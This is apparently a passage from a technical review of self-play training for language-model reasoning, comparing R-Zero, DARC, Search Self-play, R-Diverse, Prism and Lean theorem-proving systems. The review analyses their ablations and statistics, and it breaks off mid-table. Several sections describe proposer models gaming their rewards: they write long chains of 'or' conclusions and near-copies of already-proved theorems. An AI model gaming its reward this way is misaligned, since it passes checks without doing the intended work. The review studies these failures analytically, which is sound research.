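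Researchers had encountered this problem before. *STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025), an earlier system for Lean, trains its proposer only on theorems that the reasoner can barely prove and that pass hand-written filters for elegance. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, show why a count of proved theorems can mislead. They model theorems as a network, linking two theorems if every prover of a given type would succeed about equally often on both. If the network is well connected, a proposer that moves at random between linked theorems is enough to make the number of provable theorems grow exponentially. But that growth could consist entirely of ever longer arithmetic problems. They suggest instead counting the theorems within a few steps of those the prover can already prove. If two provers can each prove six theorems, the one whose theorems are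 spread over two regions of the network has more within reach than the one whose theorems are all in one region.

### Removing the judge, the targets and the training

Bailey and colleagues measure success by the share of targets the reasoner has solved at least once during training. They fit a curve to this share to estimate the ceiling it would eventually reach.

| Run | Proposer sees unsolved targets | Proposer learns | Judge | Result |
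|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | Yes | Yes | Yes | Ceiling of 67.1% |
| No judge | Yes | Yes | No | Ceiling of 65.5% |
| Frozen proposer | Yes | No | No | Below the no-judge run, above plain reinforcement learning |
| No targets shown | No | Yes | No | No better than plain reinforcement learning |

Without the judge, the proposer began to write many more solvable theorems after about 4 million responses. By then it was relying on conclusions that joined statements with "or". More than 80% of its theorems eventually had such conclusions, compared with under 10% of the targets, and its average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the length of a target's. The reasoner had more material to train on than in the full system but solved fewer targets.

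With the judge, both measures stayed close to those of the targets. The judge's instructions partly guarantee this, because they give a score of zero to long chains of unrelated "or" clauses. Bailey and colleagues wrote those instructions during a long test run, reading the proposer's theorems for flaws and telling the judge to mark them down. The low share of "or" conclusions therefore shows that the judge enforced its rules, but only the solve rate can show that the rules helped. Anyone applying the method to a new field would probably have to watch a run degenerate before they could write the rules. A frozen judge may also miss new kinds of flaws in the proposer's later theorems.

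When the proposer saw no targets, its prompt asked only for an interesting theorem of moderate difficulty. It learned to write plenty of hard but solvable theorems, but practising on them didn't raise the solve rate above that of plain reinforcement learning. This run also lacked the judge, so the fair comparison is with the no-judge run, and removing the targets made a larger difference than removing the judge. *GASP* (Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues, for programming, that hard problems aren't necessarily informative, and it also steers the proposer with real problems that the model finds very hard.

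With a frozen proposer, theorems useful for training gradually ran out as the reasoner learned to prove the kinds that the proposer could write. Without them, the method is just reinforcement learning on the targets. This run also had no judge, but that makes no difference because the judge acts only through the proposer's reward. Bailey and colleagues could have used the judge to select among several theorems from the frozen proposer, which would have separated the value of good selection from the value of training the proposer.

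The frozen proposer also did worse over the whole run than the proposer trained without a judge, even though the trained one ended up writing chains of "or". This is presumably because the trained proposer wrote good theorems for a long time first.

The number of solvable theorems per round does not reliably show whether a run is going well, since it rose when the proposer degenerated and fell when the proposer was frozen. The reasoner's reward can also be misleading. One test of *Search Self-play* (2025), which trains search agents on questions that the model writes, penalized the proposer for invalid questions instead of giving it a reward of zero. The proposer's output became more random, and the share of valid questions fell toward zero. Meanwhile, the reasoner's reward rose because the reasoner was training repeatedly on a small store of old questions.

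### How much the judge adds

The fitted curve for the share of solved targets after C responses is

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

where R₀ is the starting share, A the ceiling, M the midpoint of the rise and B its steepness. To see how far the ceiling depends on individual points, Bailey and colleagues refitted the full system's curve 100 times, each time on a random half of the data. The ceiling varied with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. They advise caution about differences smaller than that.

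The 1.6-point gap between 67.1% and 65.5%, about 53 targets, passes their test, but both ceilings are estimates. If the second is as uncertain as the first, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, the same size as the gap. Refitting also doesn't show how much a second training run would differ from the first. The full system's lead at every point in training is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the measure is cumulative and an early lead tends to persist.

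The full system's advantage over plain reinforcement learning is more convincing, with a ceiling 7% higher, but some of the supporting comparisons exaggerate it. Bailey and colleagues report that their 7-billion-parameter model overtook DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter version, but the small model had about 1,600 attempts at each target over 200 rounds of training, while the large one had four. They also report that the full system, in 8 million responses, solved almost 10% of the 1,346 targets that plain reinforcement learning never solved in 4 million. A second run of plain reinforcement learning would probably have solved some of these too, because the group includes targets that the first run missed by chance.

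For the last 300 targets that the system solved, the theorems written for a target were more often suitable for training as the reasoner came closer to solving it. One would expect this even if the theorems didn't help, because a reasoner that can nearly prove a theorem can usually prove simpler versions of it.

All of this evidence comes from one model size and one field. Lean makes the proposer's job unusually easy, because the proposer only has to state a theorem and the checker verifies the proofs. In programming, it would also have to write the tests. The public code repository has a script for every ablation, so researchers with eight high-end GPUs could at least repeat the Lean runs and measure how much they vary.

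### How low entropy starves the proposer

The judge had no chance to help when Bailey and colleagues changed the way the reasoner learned. They compared two objectives. The first, CISPO, is a relative of GRPO with the same group advantages. A token contributes

clip(ρ, 0, 4) · A · log π

where ρ is the importance ratio, A the advantage and π the token's probability. The optimizer treats the clipped ratio as a constant, so clipping limits a token's weight without removing the token from the update. A token with a ratio of 10 and an advantage of −1 has a weight of −4, where GRPO would give it −10.

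The second objective, REINFORCE-1/2, uses only correct proofs of problems that the reasoner solves in at most half of its attempts. It weights each proof by the inverse of its length.

| Correct proofs out of 8 | CISPO advantage, correct / wrong | REINFORCE-1/2 weight, correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 / −0.38 | 1 / 0 |
| 4 | +1 / −1 | 1 / 0 |
| 7 | +0.38 / −2.65 | 0 / 0 |

CISPO keeps training on a problem until all eight attempts succeed, while REINFORCE-1/2 drops it once more than half do, so the model can keep producing different proofs. This may explain why entropy fell more slowly under REINFORCE-1/2, even though its learning rate was three times as high. But the objectives also differ in how they treat failures, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two differences.

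Under CISPO, the reasoner's entropy collapsed quickly. A nearly deterministic reasoner writes almost the same proof each time it attempts a theorem. That proof is either right or wrong, so the probability of success moves toward 1 or 0, and most measured solve rates are exactly 0 or 1.

The proposer earns nothing for a theorem with a solve rate of 0, by rule, or for one with a solve rate of 1, because 1 − s is then 0. The few theorems that earn a reward are mostly hard ones that the reasoner happened to prove once, so luck largely determines which theorems the proposer learns from. Rescaling makes this worse, because the theorem with the highest reward in the batch always gets a weight of 1, however small that reward was. The proposer can no longer learn to match its theorems to the reasoner. The reasoner also learns little, because a theorem with eight identical results gives zero advantage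 under CISPO.

In this run, the proposer and the judge added essentially nothing, as the ceiling was the same as for CISPO without them. With REINFORCE-1/2, solve rates stayed spread out, the proposer learned, and the reasoner's entropy remained stable. Entropy fell slowly under the same objective without a proposer, so a supply of new theorems seems to help maintain the variety the proposer depends on.

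The comparison may be somewhat unfair to CISPO. Bailey and colleagues chose each learning rate by the solve rate after 500,000 responses, or about 19 rounds on the targets. The learning rate that does best over 19 rounds may do so by making the output less varied early on, which is harmful over 200 rounds. They say CISPO could work with an extra safeguard, such as an entropy bonus or a KL penalty.

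### Entropy by role in Absolute Zero

In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) found that entropy fell during Absolute Zero training of Qwen2.5-Coder models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. It fell more slowly when they trained the smaller model without the proposer's updates. They suggest that updating two roles doubles the pressure on the shared weights. If so, the slower decline may only reflect less training per step. Comparing the runs after equal numbers of updates would show whether the proposer's updates are especially harmful.

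This frozen proposer shares weights with the reasoner, so every update for the reasoner still changed what the proposer wrote. In the Lean experiment, the frozen proposer's weights were fixed. The slower entropy decay here is therefore compatible with the exhausted supply of problems in Lean.

The proposer's entropy stayed above the reasoner's at both model sizes. It was also higher in Seirênes, and Zhang and colleagues interpreted the gap as a sign of continued exploration. But in Absolute Zero the gap persisted while overall entropy was collapsing, so it can't be good evidence of a healthy proposer.

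Chae and colleagues also tried a different difficulty reward, 1 − 2|s − 0.5|, which is highest when the reasoner's success rate s is 0.5. It barely affected entropy and lowered final accuracy by 2%. The main weakness of difficulty rewards is that equally difficult problems can have very different value, and changing the preferred difficulty doesn't help with that.

They doubt that self-play of this kind teaches anything fundamentally new. The trained models beat the originals when allowed a few tries per problem. With many tries, the originals did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Chae and colleagues prove that the training can't produce a solution that the original model gives zero probability. Language models hardly ever assign exactly zero, so the practical question is how far training can raise the probability of very rare solutions. The Lean results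 suggest that well-chosen intermediate problems help raise it.

### Rewarding problems for where they move the reasoner

*CompassPlay* (2026) describes a reward that tries to measure a problem's value directly. It needs a set of reference tasks that represent what the reasoner should get better at. Let g be the gradient of the reasoner's loss on a correct solution to the new problem, and g_ref the gradient of its loss on the reference solutions. A small training step of size η on the new problem lowers the reference loss by approximately η times the inner product of g and g_ref. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

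(g · g_ref) / (‖g‖ ‖g_ref‖)

It is 1 when training on the new problem would move the weights in exactly the same direction as training on the reference tasks, and negative when it would move them the wrong way. Dividing by the lengths prevents the proposer from earning a higher reward just by writing problems with large gradients. Only problems with a solve rate strictly between 0 and 1 are eligible, so a reasoner with very low entropy would leave this proposer, too, with few problems that could earn a reward.

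In programming, the new reward replaced the difficulty reward in Absolute Zero, with 32 mathematics problems as the reference. Over three runs with each reward, average accuracy on programming benchmarks was 58.4% with the new reward and 56.9% with the old one. On mathematics, it was 50.4% and 47.7%. The programming gain is well outside the variation between runs, but the mathematics gain is only about one and a half standard errors. Computing the gradients also takes time, so when both methods are stopped at 69 GPU-hours, the leads shrink to 1.0 points on programming and 0.7 points on mathematics. A single run that didn't train the proposer scored 48.0% on mathematics, slightly above the average with the difficulty reward.

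In Lean, *CompassPlay* used the same 3,323 targets as Bailey and colleagues, but the proposer was given theorems that the reasoner had already proved and wrote variations on them. The proof of the original theorem served as the reference. The proposer soon learned to copy the theorem, which is the surest way to match a gradient. At iteration 39, 77.5% of its eligible theorems were the original with the names changed. By iteration 75, 96% were near-copies by a measure of shared words. Under the difficulty reward, copying had fallen below 1% by iteration 40.

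Multiplying the reward by one minus the share of overlapping words nearly eliminated the copying. With this correction, the reasoner solved 2,031 targets in 150 iterations, compared with 2,010 under the difficulty reward. It reached 2,010 after 93 iterations, which saved 40% of the computing time. The saving sounds much larger than the lead of 21 targets because the reasoner solved so few new targets after iteration 93.

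Averaged over iterations 15 to 115, the corrected reward was 13.6 targets ahead of the difficulty reward. The uncorrected reward was also ahead, by 3.1 targets, even though most of its theorems were copies of ones the reasoner had already proved. This suggests that small leads like these may be noise, and each Lean method was run only once.

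## R-Zero, where question difficulty swings from round to round

A proposer's reward usually depends on the current reasoner, so what counts as a good question changes whenever the reasoner does. In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained the two roles in turns, and benchmark scores rose for three rounds and fell in the fourth. In *DARC*, Fan, Ye and Lin (2026) attribute this kind of instability to the proposer's changing objective, and prove that it can make a correct update harmful. However, their proof covers a narrow case, and joint training has worked well elsewhere when the answers were reliable. Worsening labels are at least as likely a cause of the decline in *R-Zero*.

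### One role at a time

R-Zero starts with two copies of a base model, one for each role, and no problems or answers. Each round has two halves. In the first half, the reasoner's weights stay frozen while the proposer writes mathematics questions and takes five GRPO steps. The reasoner answers each question ten times. If p is the share of answers that match the most common one, the question earns

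1 − 2|p − 0.5|

minus a penalty for resembling other questions in the batch. Five matching answers out of ten earn 1, eight earn 0.4 and ten earn 0.

In the second half, the frozen proposer writes 8,000 questions, and the reasoner answers each one ten times. A question enters the training set if between three and seven answers agree, and the most common answer becomes its label. The reasoner then takes 15 GRPO steps, with a reward of 1 for each answer that matches the label. The labels stay fixed during those steps, unlike the votes in Pu and colleagues' agreement reward, but the updated reasoner produces the next round's labels.

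Huang and colleagues aim for 50% because a right-or-wrong reward varies most there, which gives the reasoner the strongest signal. But p measures agreement rather than correctness, so an ambiguous question with two equally plausible answers earns 1, just like a question the reasoner gets right half the time. Aiming for 50% also favors questions on which a vote is unreliable. When only three answers out of ten agree, changing one answer can change the label.

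### Three rounds of gains and a fourth of losses

The main results are for Qwen3-4B-Base, averaged over seven mathematics benchmarks. Huang and colleagues estimated how many labels were right by comparing them with stronger models' answers. They also tried a variant in which one model plays both roles.

| Round | Average, separate models | Labels right, by GPT-4o | Labels right, by Gemini | Average, one shared model | Labels right, one shared model |
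|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6 | | | 42.6 | |
| 1 | 48.1 | 79% | 71% | 47.3 | 63% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 69% | 56% | 47.0 | 47% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 63% | 49% | 45.6 | 33% |
| 4 | 46.5 | | 42% | 43.9 | 34% |

With separate models, most of the gain came in the first round. The next two rounds together added 1.0 point, and the score fell by 2.6 points in the fourth. Training the proposer helped at first, since a reasoner trained on questions from an untrained proposer reached only 44.4.

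GPT-4o's and Gemini's estimates of label accuracy differ by up to 14 points, so the true accuracy is uncertain, but both estimates fall steadily. By these estimates, between 37% and 51% of the labels were wrong by the third round.

Huang and colleagues nevertheless doubt that wrong labels are the main cause of the decline. A model with 0.6 billion parameters began to decline after the first round, when 71% of its labels were right, while the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until only 49% were right. They suggest that a model trained only on its own output may lose variety or amplify its own biases. Their comparison rules out a single level of label accuracy below which every model declines. But wrong labels could still be the main cause, because a smaller model may tolerate fewer errors, and because errors from majority votes do more harm when they all push the model the same way.

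The shared model's results also suggest that inaccurate labels cause the decline. Its labels were less accurate in every round, and its benchmark average peaked after the first. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself. Sharing weights can't be harmful in every setup, since Seirênes used shared weights for 2,100 updates, with reference answers from outside the model.

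### Exact gradients that lead away from equilibrium

Two learners can destabilize each other even when every reward is correct. The standard example is a game in which one player chooses a number x and tries to raise the product xy, while the other chooses y and tries to lower it. At the equilibrium, both numbers are zero. If the players take gradient steps of size h at the same time, the new values are

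x′ = x + hy

y′ = y − hx

When one squares these and adds them, the terms containing xy cancel, which leaves

x′² + y′² = (1 + h²)(x² + y²)

Every step therefore takes the players further from equilibrium, although both follow their exact gradients. With a step size h of 0.1, the squared distance grows by 1% per step and reaches 2.7 times its starting value after 100 steps. Smaller steps slow this drift but don't stop it. A thousand steps of 0.01, which have the same total length, increase the squared distance by about 11%.

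Researchers used this example to explain why generative adversarial networks (GANs) were hard to train. In a GAN, one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (2016) describes gradient descent on xy as entering a stable orbit around the equilibrium. Ian Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) explains that the orbit keeps its radius only when the steps are infinitely small, and that with larger steps it can spiral outward. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) finds similar cycles in a broad class of more complicated games inspired by GANs, where finite steps can also make the cycles diverge.

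The roles in R-Zero take turns, which changes the dynamics. Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, prove that if the second player responds to the first player's new position, the two keep circling without escaping or converging. In the game xy, starting from x = 1 and y = 0 with a step size h of 0.1, the squared distance from the origin stays between 0.95 and 1.06. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) gives the largest step size for which such games stay bounded, which is 2 for xy.

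Longer turns lower that limit. While the opponent is frozen, a player's gradient in this game doesn't change, so five steps of size h are the same as one step of size 5h. The circling stays bounded only while the product of the two players' combined steps is below 4. With turns of 5 and 15 steps, as in R-Zero, h must be below about 0.23. This number doesn't translate directly to a language model's learning rate, but it suggests that frequent short turns are safer than a few long ones.

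Gidel and colleagues also study a remedy called extrapolation. Both players take a trial step, compute their gradients at the position they reach, and apply those gradients from their original position. In the xy game, this multiplies the squared distance by 1 − h² + h⁴, which is below 1 for any h below 1, so the players converge. The equivalent in R-Zero would be to train the proposer against a trial version of the next reasoner, which would roughly double the computation needed to train the reasoner.

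The xy game is only a loose analogy for R-Zero because it is zero-sum, whereas R-Zero's proposer is rewarded most when the reasoner's answers are evenly split. Fan and colleagues use a model that includes this incentive.

### A correct step that becomes wrong

In their model, a single number a stands for the reasoner's ability and another number d for a question's difficulty. The reasoner succeeds with probability

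1 / (1 + e^(d − a))

which is one half when d equals a. The proposer's objective is highest at that point and falls as the success rate moves away from one half in either direction.

Suppose the reasoner's ability is 0 and all questions have a difficulty of about 0.2. The success rate is 0.45, so the questions are slightly too hard, and the proposer's gradient points toward easier ones. The reasoner then trains, and its ability rises by 0.5. Its success rate on the same questions is now 0.57, so they are too easy. If the proposer's step had lowered the difficulty to 0.1, the success rate would be 0.60, even further from the target, because the step was based on the reasoner's ability before training.

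A theorem by Fan and colleagues generalizes this example. If nearly all questions lie between the reasoner's old and new ability, any sufficiently small step that improves the proposer's current objective worsens its next objective. This also applies when the reasoner gets worse. The gradients are exact and the step is small, so neither sampling noise nor a high learning rate causes the problem.

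Fan and colleagues call this a structural instability of training the roles against each other, but the theorem covers only one step and one dimension of difficulty, and it applies only when the questions' difficulty lies in a particular interval. In the example, questions at difficulty 0.6 would be too hard both before and after the reasoner's update, so the step toward easier ones would still be correct. Questions at −0.2 would be too easy both times.

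The model doesn't imply lasting swings either. In the next round, the gradient correctly points toward harder questions. If the reasoner keeps gaining 0.5 per round while the proposer moves by only 0.1, the questions fall further behind each round and the gradient never reverses again. It would reverse repeatedly only if the proposer took larger steps than the reasoner, or if the reasoner's ability went up and down.

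R-Zero's schedule weakens the argument further. In the theorem, the value of a proposer update depends on the reasoner that comes after it. But in R-Zero, the proposer trains against that new reasoner for five steps before writing any questions for it. An update that has become wrong for the new reasoner therefore only gives the proposer a worse starting point, which those five steps may correct.

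### Easier questions in the fourth round

To look for swings in question difficulty in a real run, Fan and colleagues reproduced R-Zero and tested each round's reasoner on every round's questions, using DeepSeek-V3.2's answers as the reference. If training had progressed steadily, later questions would have been harder for every reasoner, and later reasoners would have done better on every set of questions.

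R-Zero's third-round questions were harder than those before them, the fourth-round questions were easier for every reasoner, and the fifth-round questions were harder again. When the reasoner and the questions came from the same round, accuracy averaged about 0.443. It stayed below 0.5 in every round and didn't get closer to 0.5 over time.

The swing in difficulty is fairly convincing, because it appears for every reasoner. The average accuracy of 0.443 is much weaker evidence that the proposer missed its target, because a proposer that hit the target exactly could produce the same figure. R-Zero's target is 50% agreement with the most common answer, and that answer is often wrong. Suppose the most common answer always gets half the votes and is right on 70% of questions. Those questions add 0.35 to the average accuracy. If the right answer gets 30% of the votes on the remaining questions,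 they add 0.09, for a total of 0.44.

It is also unclear whether stale gradients caused the swing. With only five updates per round, random variation in the sampled questions could have changed the proposer substantially. If the third-round reasoner had gotten worse, easier questions would have been the correct response.

Huang and colleagues ran a smaller test of the same kind, using 200 questions from each of the first three rounds and GPT-4o's answers as the reference.

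| Questions | Base model | Reasoner after round 1 | Reasoner after round 2 | Reasoner after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 48.0% | 59.0% | 57.0% | 61.0% |
| Round 2 | 52.5% | 53.0% | 51.5% | 53.5% |
| Round 3 | 44.0% | 47.0% | 45.0% | 50.5% |

R-Zero concludes that the questions became progressively harder, citing the first-round reasoner's fall from 59% to 47%. But the base model did slightly better on the second round's questions than on the first's. The second-round reasoner also did slightly worse than the first-round one on all three question sets, although its benchmark average was higher. Each percentage has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so these small reversals may be due to chance. The third round's questions look harder than the first's, but the table can't show whether difficulty rose steadily in between.

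### A proposer with a fixed target

Fan and colleagues' remedy is to finish training the proposer before the reasoner's training starts. The proposer receives a document and a target success rate of 80%, 50% or 20%, and writes a question based on the document. A frozen copy of the base model then attempts the question eight times without seeing the document. If D is its success rate and τ the target, the proposer earns

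1 − |D − τ|

With a target accuracy of 50%, a question the frozen model gets right three times out of eight earns a reward of 0.875. A question that isn't based on the document earns −1. In *Search Self-play*, a much smaller penalty for invalid questions ruined the proposer's training, but that system used REINFORCE without a baseline. Under GRPO, which Fan and colleagues use, valid questions still get positive advantages when others in the group are invalid.

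The frozen model never changes, so the proposer's objective stays fixed and the theorem no longer applies. The trained proposer writes up to 60,000 questions, and the reasoner works through them once, from easy to hard. The reasoner's labels still come from majority votes, but the copy that votes can read the document.

The proposer's reward rose and then leveled off, and the reasoner's score on a separate mathematics test climbed without collapsing. The table gives average scores over nine benchmarks in mathematics and general reasoning. SPICE also draws its questions from documents, but it trains the two roles against each other.

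| Starting model | Before training | R-Zero | SPICE | DARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 41.9 | 48.2 | 50.2 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 49.9 | 53.7 | 53.9 | 56.3 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 24.6 | 35.2 | 38.4 | 40.6 |

The comparison with R-Zero favors DARC because DARC had 20,000 documents and R-Zero had none. SPICE is a fairer comparison because Fan and colleagues ran it on the same documents, and DARC scores 2.0 to 2.4 points higher.

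An ablation suggests that the fixed difficulty target explains little of the lead over R-Zero. When Fan and colleagues replaced their trained proposer with Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model they hadn't trained to write questions, the mathematics average fell from 66.7 to 65.5, still 4.4 points above R-Zero's 61.1. Qwen3-4B is stronger than the base version they trained, so the test probably understates the value of their training. None of the ablations restores a proposer reward based on the current reasoner, which would test the theorem directly.

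The documents may not have improved the labels much either. When access to the document changed the 4-billion-parameter model's performance, it helped 50.9% of the time. For documents longer than 5,000 tokens, it helped only 39.2% of the time.

A better argument for a fixed target is that the questions also work for other models. Fan and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model on questions calibrated for the 4-billion-parameter one. It scored 70.9 in mathematics, almost the same as the 71.1 it reached with questions calibrated for its own base model. Difficulty may therefore not need to follow the reasoner's ability closely. But a fixed proposer can't adjust its questions when the reasoner outgrows them, as happened with the frozen proposer in theorem proving. The later method *D²Evo* is motivated by this concern, since questions of medium difficulty are scarce and become trivial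 as the model improves.

### Training both roles together in Search Self-play

*Search Self-play* provides the strongest evidence against the idea that training the roles together is inherently unstable. One model plays both roles, and both are updated at every step. The proposer receives an answer from a fixed list, searches a collection of Wikipedia articles, and writes a question with that answer. The question enters training only if a model answers it correctly using the proposer's search results mixed with four irrelevant documents. The reasoner then makes five attempts with its own searches, and the proposer's reward is the fraction of those attempts that fail.

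An experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct compared joint training with versions in which one role stayed fixed. The scores are averages over seven question-answering benchmarks.

| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 41.5 |
| Proposer only | 41.7 |
| Reasoner only | 44.2 |
| Both roles | 49.5 |

Joint training's lead is much larger than the standard error from the choice of test questions, which is at most about one point for each average. Against a fixed proposer, the reasoner's reward quickly leveled off near 0.9, and its scores on two benchmarks rose and then fell. When both trained, the reasoner's reward rose and later dipped slightly as the questions became harder, while the benchmark scores kept improving.

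Part of the lead may come from more questions passing the check, rather than from their difficulty. In a related run with the base model, the share that passed rose from almost none to about half as the proposer learned. A fixed proposer can't improve, so its reasoner has fewer new questions to train on.

These runs lasted 150 to 200 steps, compared with 60 reasoner steps in four rounds of R-Zero. Both systems used the same learning rate and KL penalty, so neither setting explains the difference in stability. *Search Self-play* interleaved its updates much more closely, which is the safer arrangement in the xy game.

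*Search Self-play* rewards the proposer when the reasoner fails, so in Fan and colleagues' model the proposer's gradient points toward harder questions whatever the reasoner's ability. The reversal in their theorem can't occur here, because it requires a reward that peaks at an intermediate difficulty. The experiment is compatible with the theorem, but it contradicts the broader claim that a proposer can't train stably against a changing reasoner.

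Reliable answers seem to have been essential. Joint training without the check on new questions averaged 49.5 on the three simpler benchmarks and 36.7 on the four that require several searches, compared with 60.0 and 41.6 with the check. Its average over all seven without the check was about 42.2, barely above the untrained model and below the run that used the check but trained only the reasoner. The choice of algorithm mattered about as much. Joint training reached only 42.0 when the reasoner used REINFORCE, like the other role, instead of GRPO.

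R-Zero has no such check, and its labels got worse as its questions got harder. To separate the two explanations for its decline, one could repeat the four rounds with labels from a much stronger model and the same proposer reward. If scores still fell in the fourth round, the moving target would be the more likely cause.

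## Questions that repeat from one round to the next

Repetition may also explain part of R-Zero's decline. The proposer's penalty for similar questions compares only their wording and ignores earlier rounds. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that R-Zero's questions grew more alike within and across rounds while the penalty fell. Several remedies raise scores, and one kept them up for ten rounds. The ablations suggest that repetition does some harm but invalid questions do more.

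### How the penalty misses repeats

R-Zero uses BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences two texts share, to group similar questions in a batch. A question's penalty is the size of its group divided by the size of the batch, so each of 50 similar questions in a batch of 500 loses 0.1.

The proposer can lower this penalty without writing anything new. It can rephrase a question about arranging the letters of MATHEMATICS with no two vowels adjacent. It can ask for the smallest n such that 3 divides n, 4 divides n + 1 and 5 divides n + 2, then ask the same question with 5, 7 and 11 in place of 3, 4 and 5. It can also repeat a whole batch of varied questions in the next round, because the penalty covers only one batch at a time.

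*Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.6-Sol to sort 200 questions from R-Zero's fifth round by the mathematical task they set. Three tasks accounted for 59.5% of the sample, so the most common one must have had at least 40 questions. Grouping by BLEU similarity split that task's questions into 22 groups. If those groups were equal in size, each question's penalty would be about 0.01, instead of the 0.2 it would be if they were all in one group.

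### Two measures of repetition

Li, He and colleagues compare questions by how they are solved. A coding model turns each question into a short Python function, moving the numbers into the arguments and replacing names such as "apples" with x and y. A second model turns the function into a vector. The similarity of two questions is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, so a puzzle about chickens and rabbits ends up close to one about cars and their wheels.

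For a new question q and the set M of questions from earlier rounds, cross-round repetition is

½ · (highest cosine between q and any question in M) + ½ · (average cosine between q and all questions in M)

averaged over the new round's questions. Within-round repetition is the average cosine over all pairs of questions in one round.

Both measures rose in R-Zero. GPT-4o compared each new question with the three nearest earlier ones and judged 71% to be duplicates at first and 84% by the end. These percentages are high partly because GPT-4o was instructed to count two questions as duplicates if they use the same technique, such as the quadratic formula.

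Some of the rise across rounds is also automatic, because the stock of earlier questions keeps growing. If a proposer drew 8,000 questions per round from 10,000 equally likely types, 55% of its questions in the second round and 96% in the fifth would match a type from an earlier round, even though the proposer hadn't changed. Measuring repetition within each round avoids this problem. So does a count by Li, Huang and colleagues, which shows real narrowing, with the five most common types growing from 17% of R-Zero's training questions in round one to 69% in round five.

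### R-Diverse and a memory of old questions

R-Diverse stores the vector of every question that passes the difficulty filter. It then subtracts this penalty from the proposer's reward:

½ · max(0, highest cosine − 0.5) + ½ · max(0, average cosine − 0.25)

A question whose cosine similarity to old questions peaks at 0.9 and averages 0.35 loses 0.25, half the largest possible difficulty reward in this system. The peak term penalizes copies of a single old question, and the average term penalizes questions similar to many old ones. R-Diverse also uses the new similarity measure instead of BLEU to compare questions within each batch, and fills 30% of the reasoner's training set with old questions to limit forgetting.

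| Round | R-Diverse, Qwen3-4B-Base | R-Diverse, Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6 | 49.2 |
| 1 | 49.0 | 54.2 |
| 2 | 50.1 | 54.7 |
| 3 | 50.7 | 55.4 |
| 4 | 51.6 | 56.0 |
| 5 | 52.6 | 56.5 |

R-Zero's score on the same seven mathematics benchmarks fell from 49.1 after three rounds to 42.9 after five with the smaller model, but only from 54.7 to 53.1 with the larger one.

In the ablations on the smaller model, the average score dropped from 52.6 to 49.9 without the memory penalty, to 51.2 without the old questions in training, and to 49.6 without either. It dropped to 50.5 without the solution-based similarity. If these scores come from the fifth round, like the full system's, they weaken the case for the memory. A system with no record of earlier rounds would have scored 49.6 when R-Zero had fallen to 42.9, so a better comparison within each batch would account for about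 two thirds of the improvement over R-Zero.

### OCNR and a detector of familiar questions

*OCNR* (Lee, Nam and colleagues, 2026) measures novelty using the reasoner's activations, which it averages across the final layer to get one vector per question. A detector keeps one central point among these vectors and learns to separate questions used in training from questions held back. The proposer receives a bonus for questions the detector scores as unfamiliar. One central point can't describe several separate clusters, so a question far from the center could still be a repeat.

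Lee and colleagues report that OCNR prevents collapse and allows many more rounds of improvement in mathematics and programming. Li, Huang and colleagues re-implemented it and found a much smaller benefit. With Qwen3-4B-Base, its best average in five rounds was 49.6, compared with 49.1 for R-Zero. With OctoThinker-3B, it scored 28.1, slightly below R-Zero's 28.3. Their version of R-Diverse reached 49.8 with the Qwen model and 28.6 with OctoThinker, so its lead over R-Zero's best score with Qwen was 0.7 points, down from 3.5. These are peak scores, so they can't show whether either method prevents a later decline.

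### Prism and a bonus for rare topics

Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, divides mathematics into 128 fixed regions before training. The method, called Prism, embeds about 12,500 problems from the MATH dataset and clusters them. It assigns each new question to the nearest cluster and keeps a running count for each cluster across rounds. The proposer's reward is

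D · (1 + 5 · e^(−n/n̄))

where n is the cluster's count and n̄ the average count. D is a difficulty score that peaks at 1 when 75% of the reasoner's answers agree and is zero below 50% or above 90%.

A question of ideal difficulty earns 6 in an unvisited cluster and 2.84 in an average one. A question with 55% agreement has a D of 0.5 and earns 3 in an unvisited cluster, more than the ideal question earns in an average one, so rarity can outweigh difficulty. Each round's proposer also starts from the latest reasoner instead of the previous proposer.

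After four rounds with Qwen3-4B-Base, Prism averaged 52.5 over seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 49.9 for R-Zero. Mishra describes the R-Zero scores as a re-run under identical conditions, but five of the seven match those in the R-Diverse paper to two decimal places. Separate training runs would be unlikely to produce that match. If the R-Zero scores were taken from earlier work, other differences in the setup could explain some of Prism's lead.

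The ablations use only MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, where a score near 80% has a standard error of about 1.8 points. R-Zero scored 79.6, the rarity bonus alone 80.5, the new starting point alone 79.1, and both together 81.0. Lowering the bonus weight from 5 to 1 gave 78.3, and raising it to 8 gave 78.8. All of these differences could be noise.

The questions themselves changed more clearly. R-Zero's questions fell into 65 of the 128 clusters, compared with 89 for the untrained model's and 107 for Prism's. R-Zero's largest cluster held 951 questions, nearly all about whether one polynomial divides another.

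### R-Few and human-written examples

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, use human-written questions to add variety. Their system, R-Few, puts up to five randomly chosen human-written questions in the proposer's prompt and adds others to the reasoner's training. The seed set is 1% or 5% of a collection of 232,000 questions. The larger set has about 11,600 questions, more than R-Zero's proposer contributes in a round.

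| Starting model | Before training | R-Zero | R-Few, 1% | R-Few, 5% |
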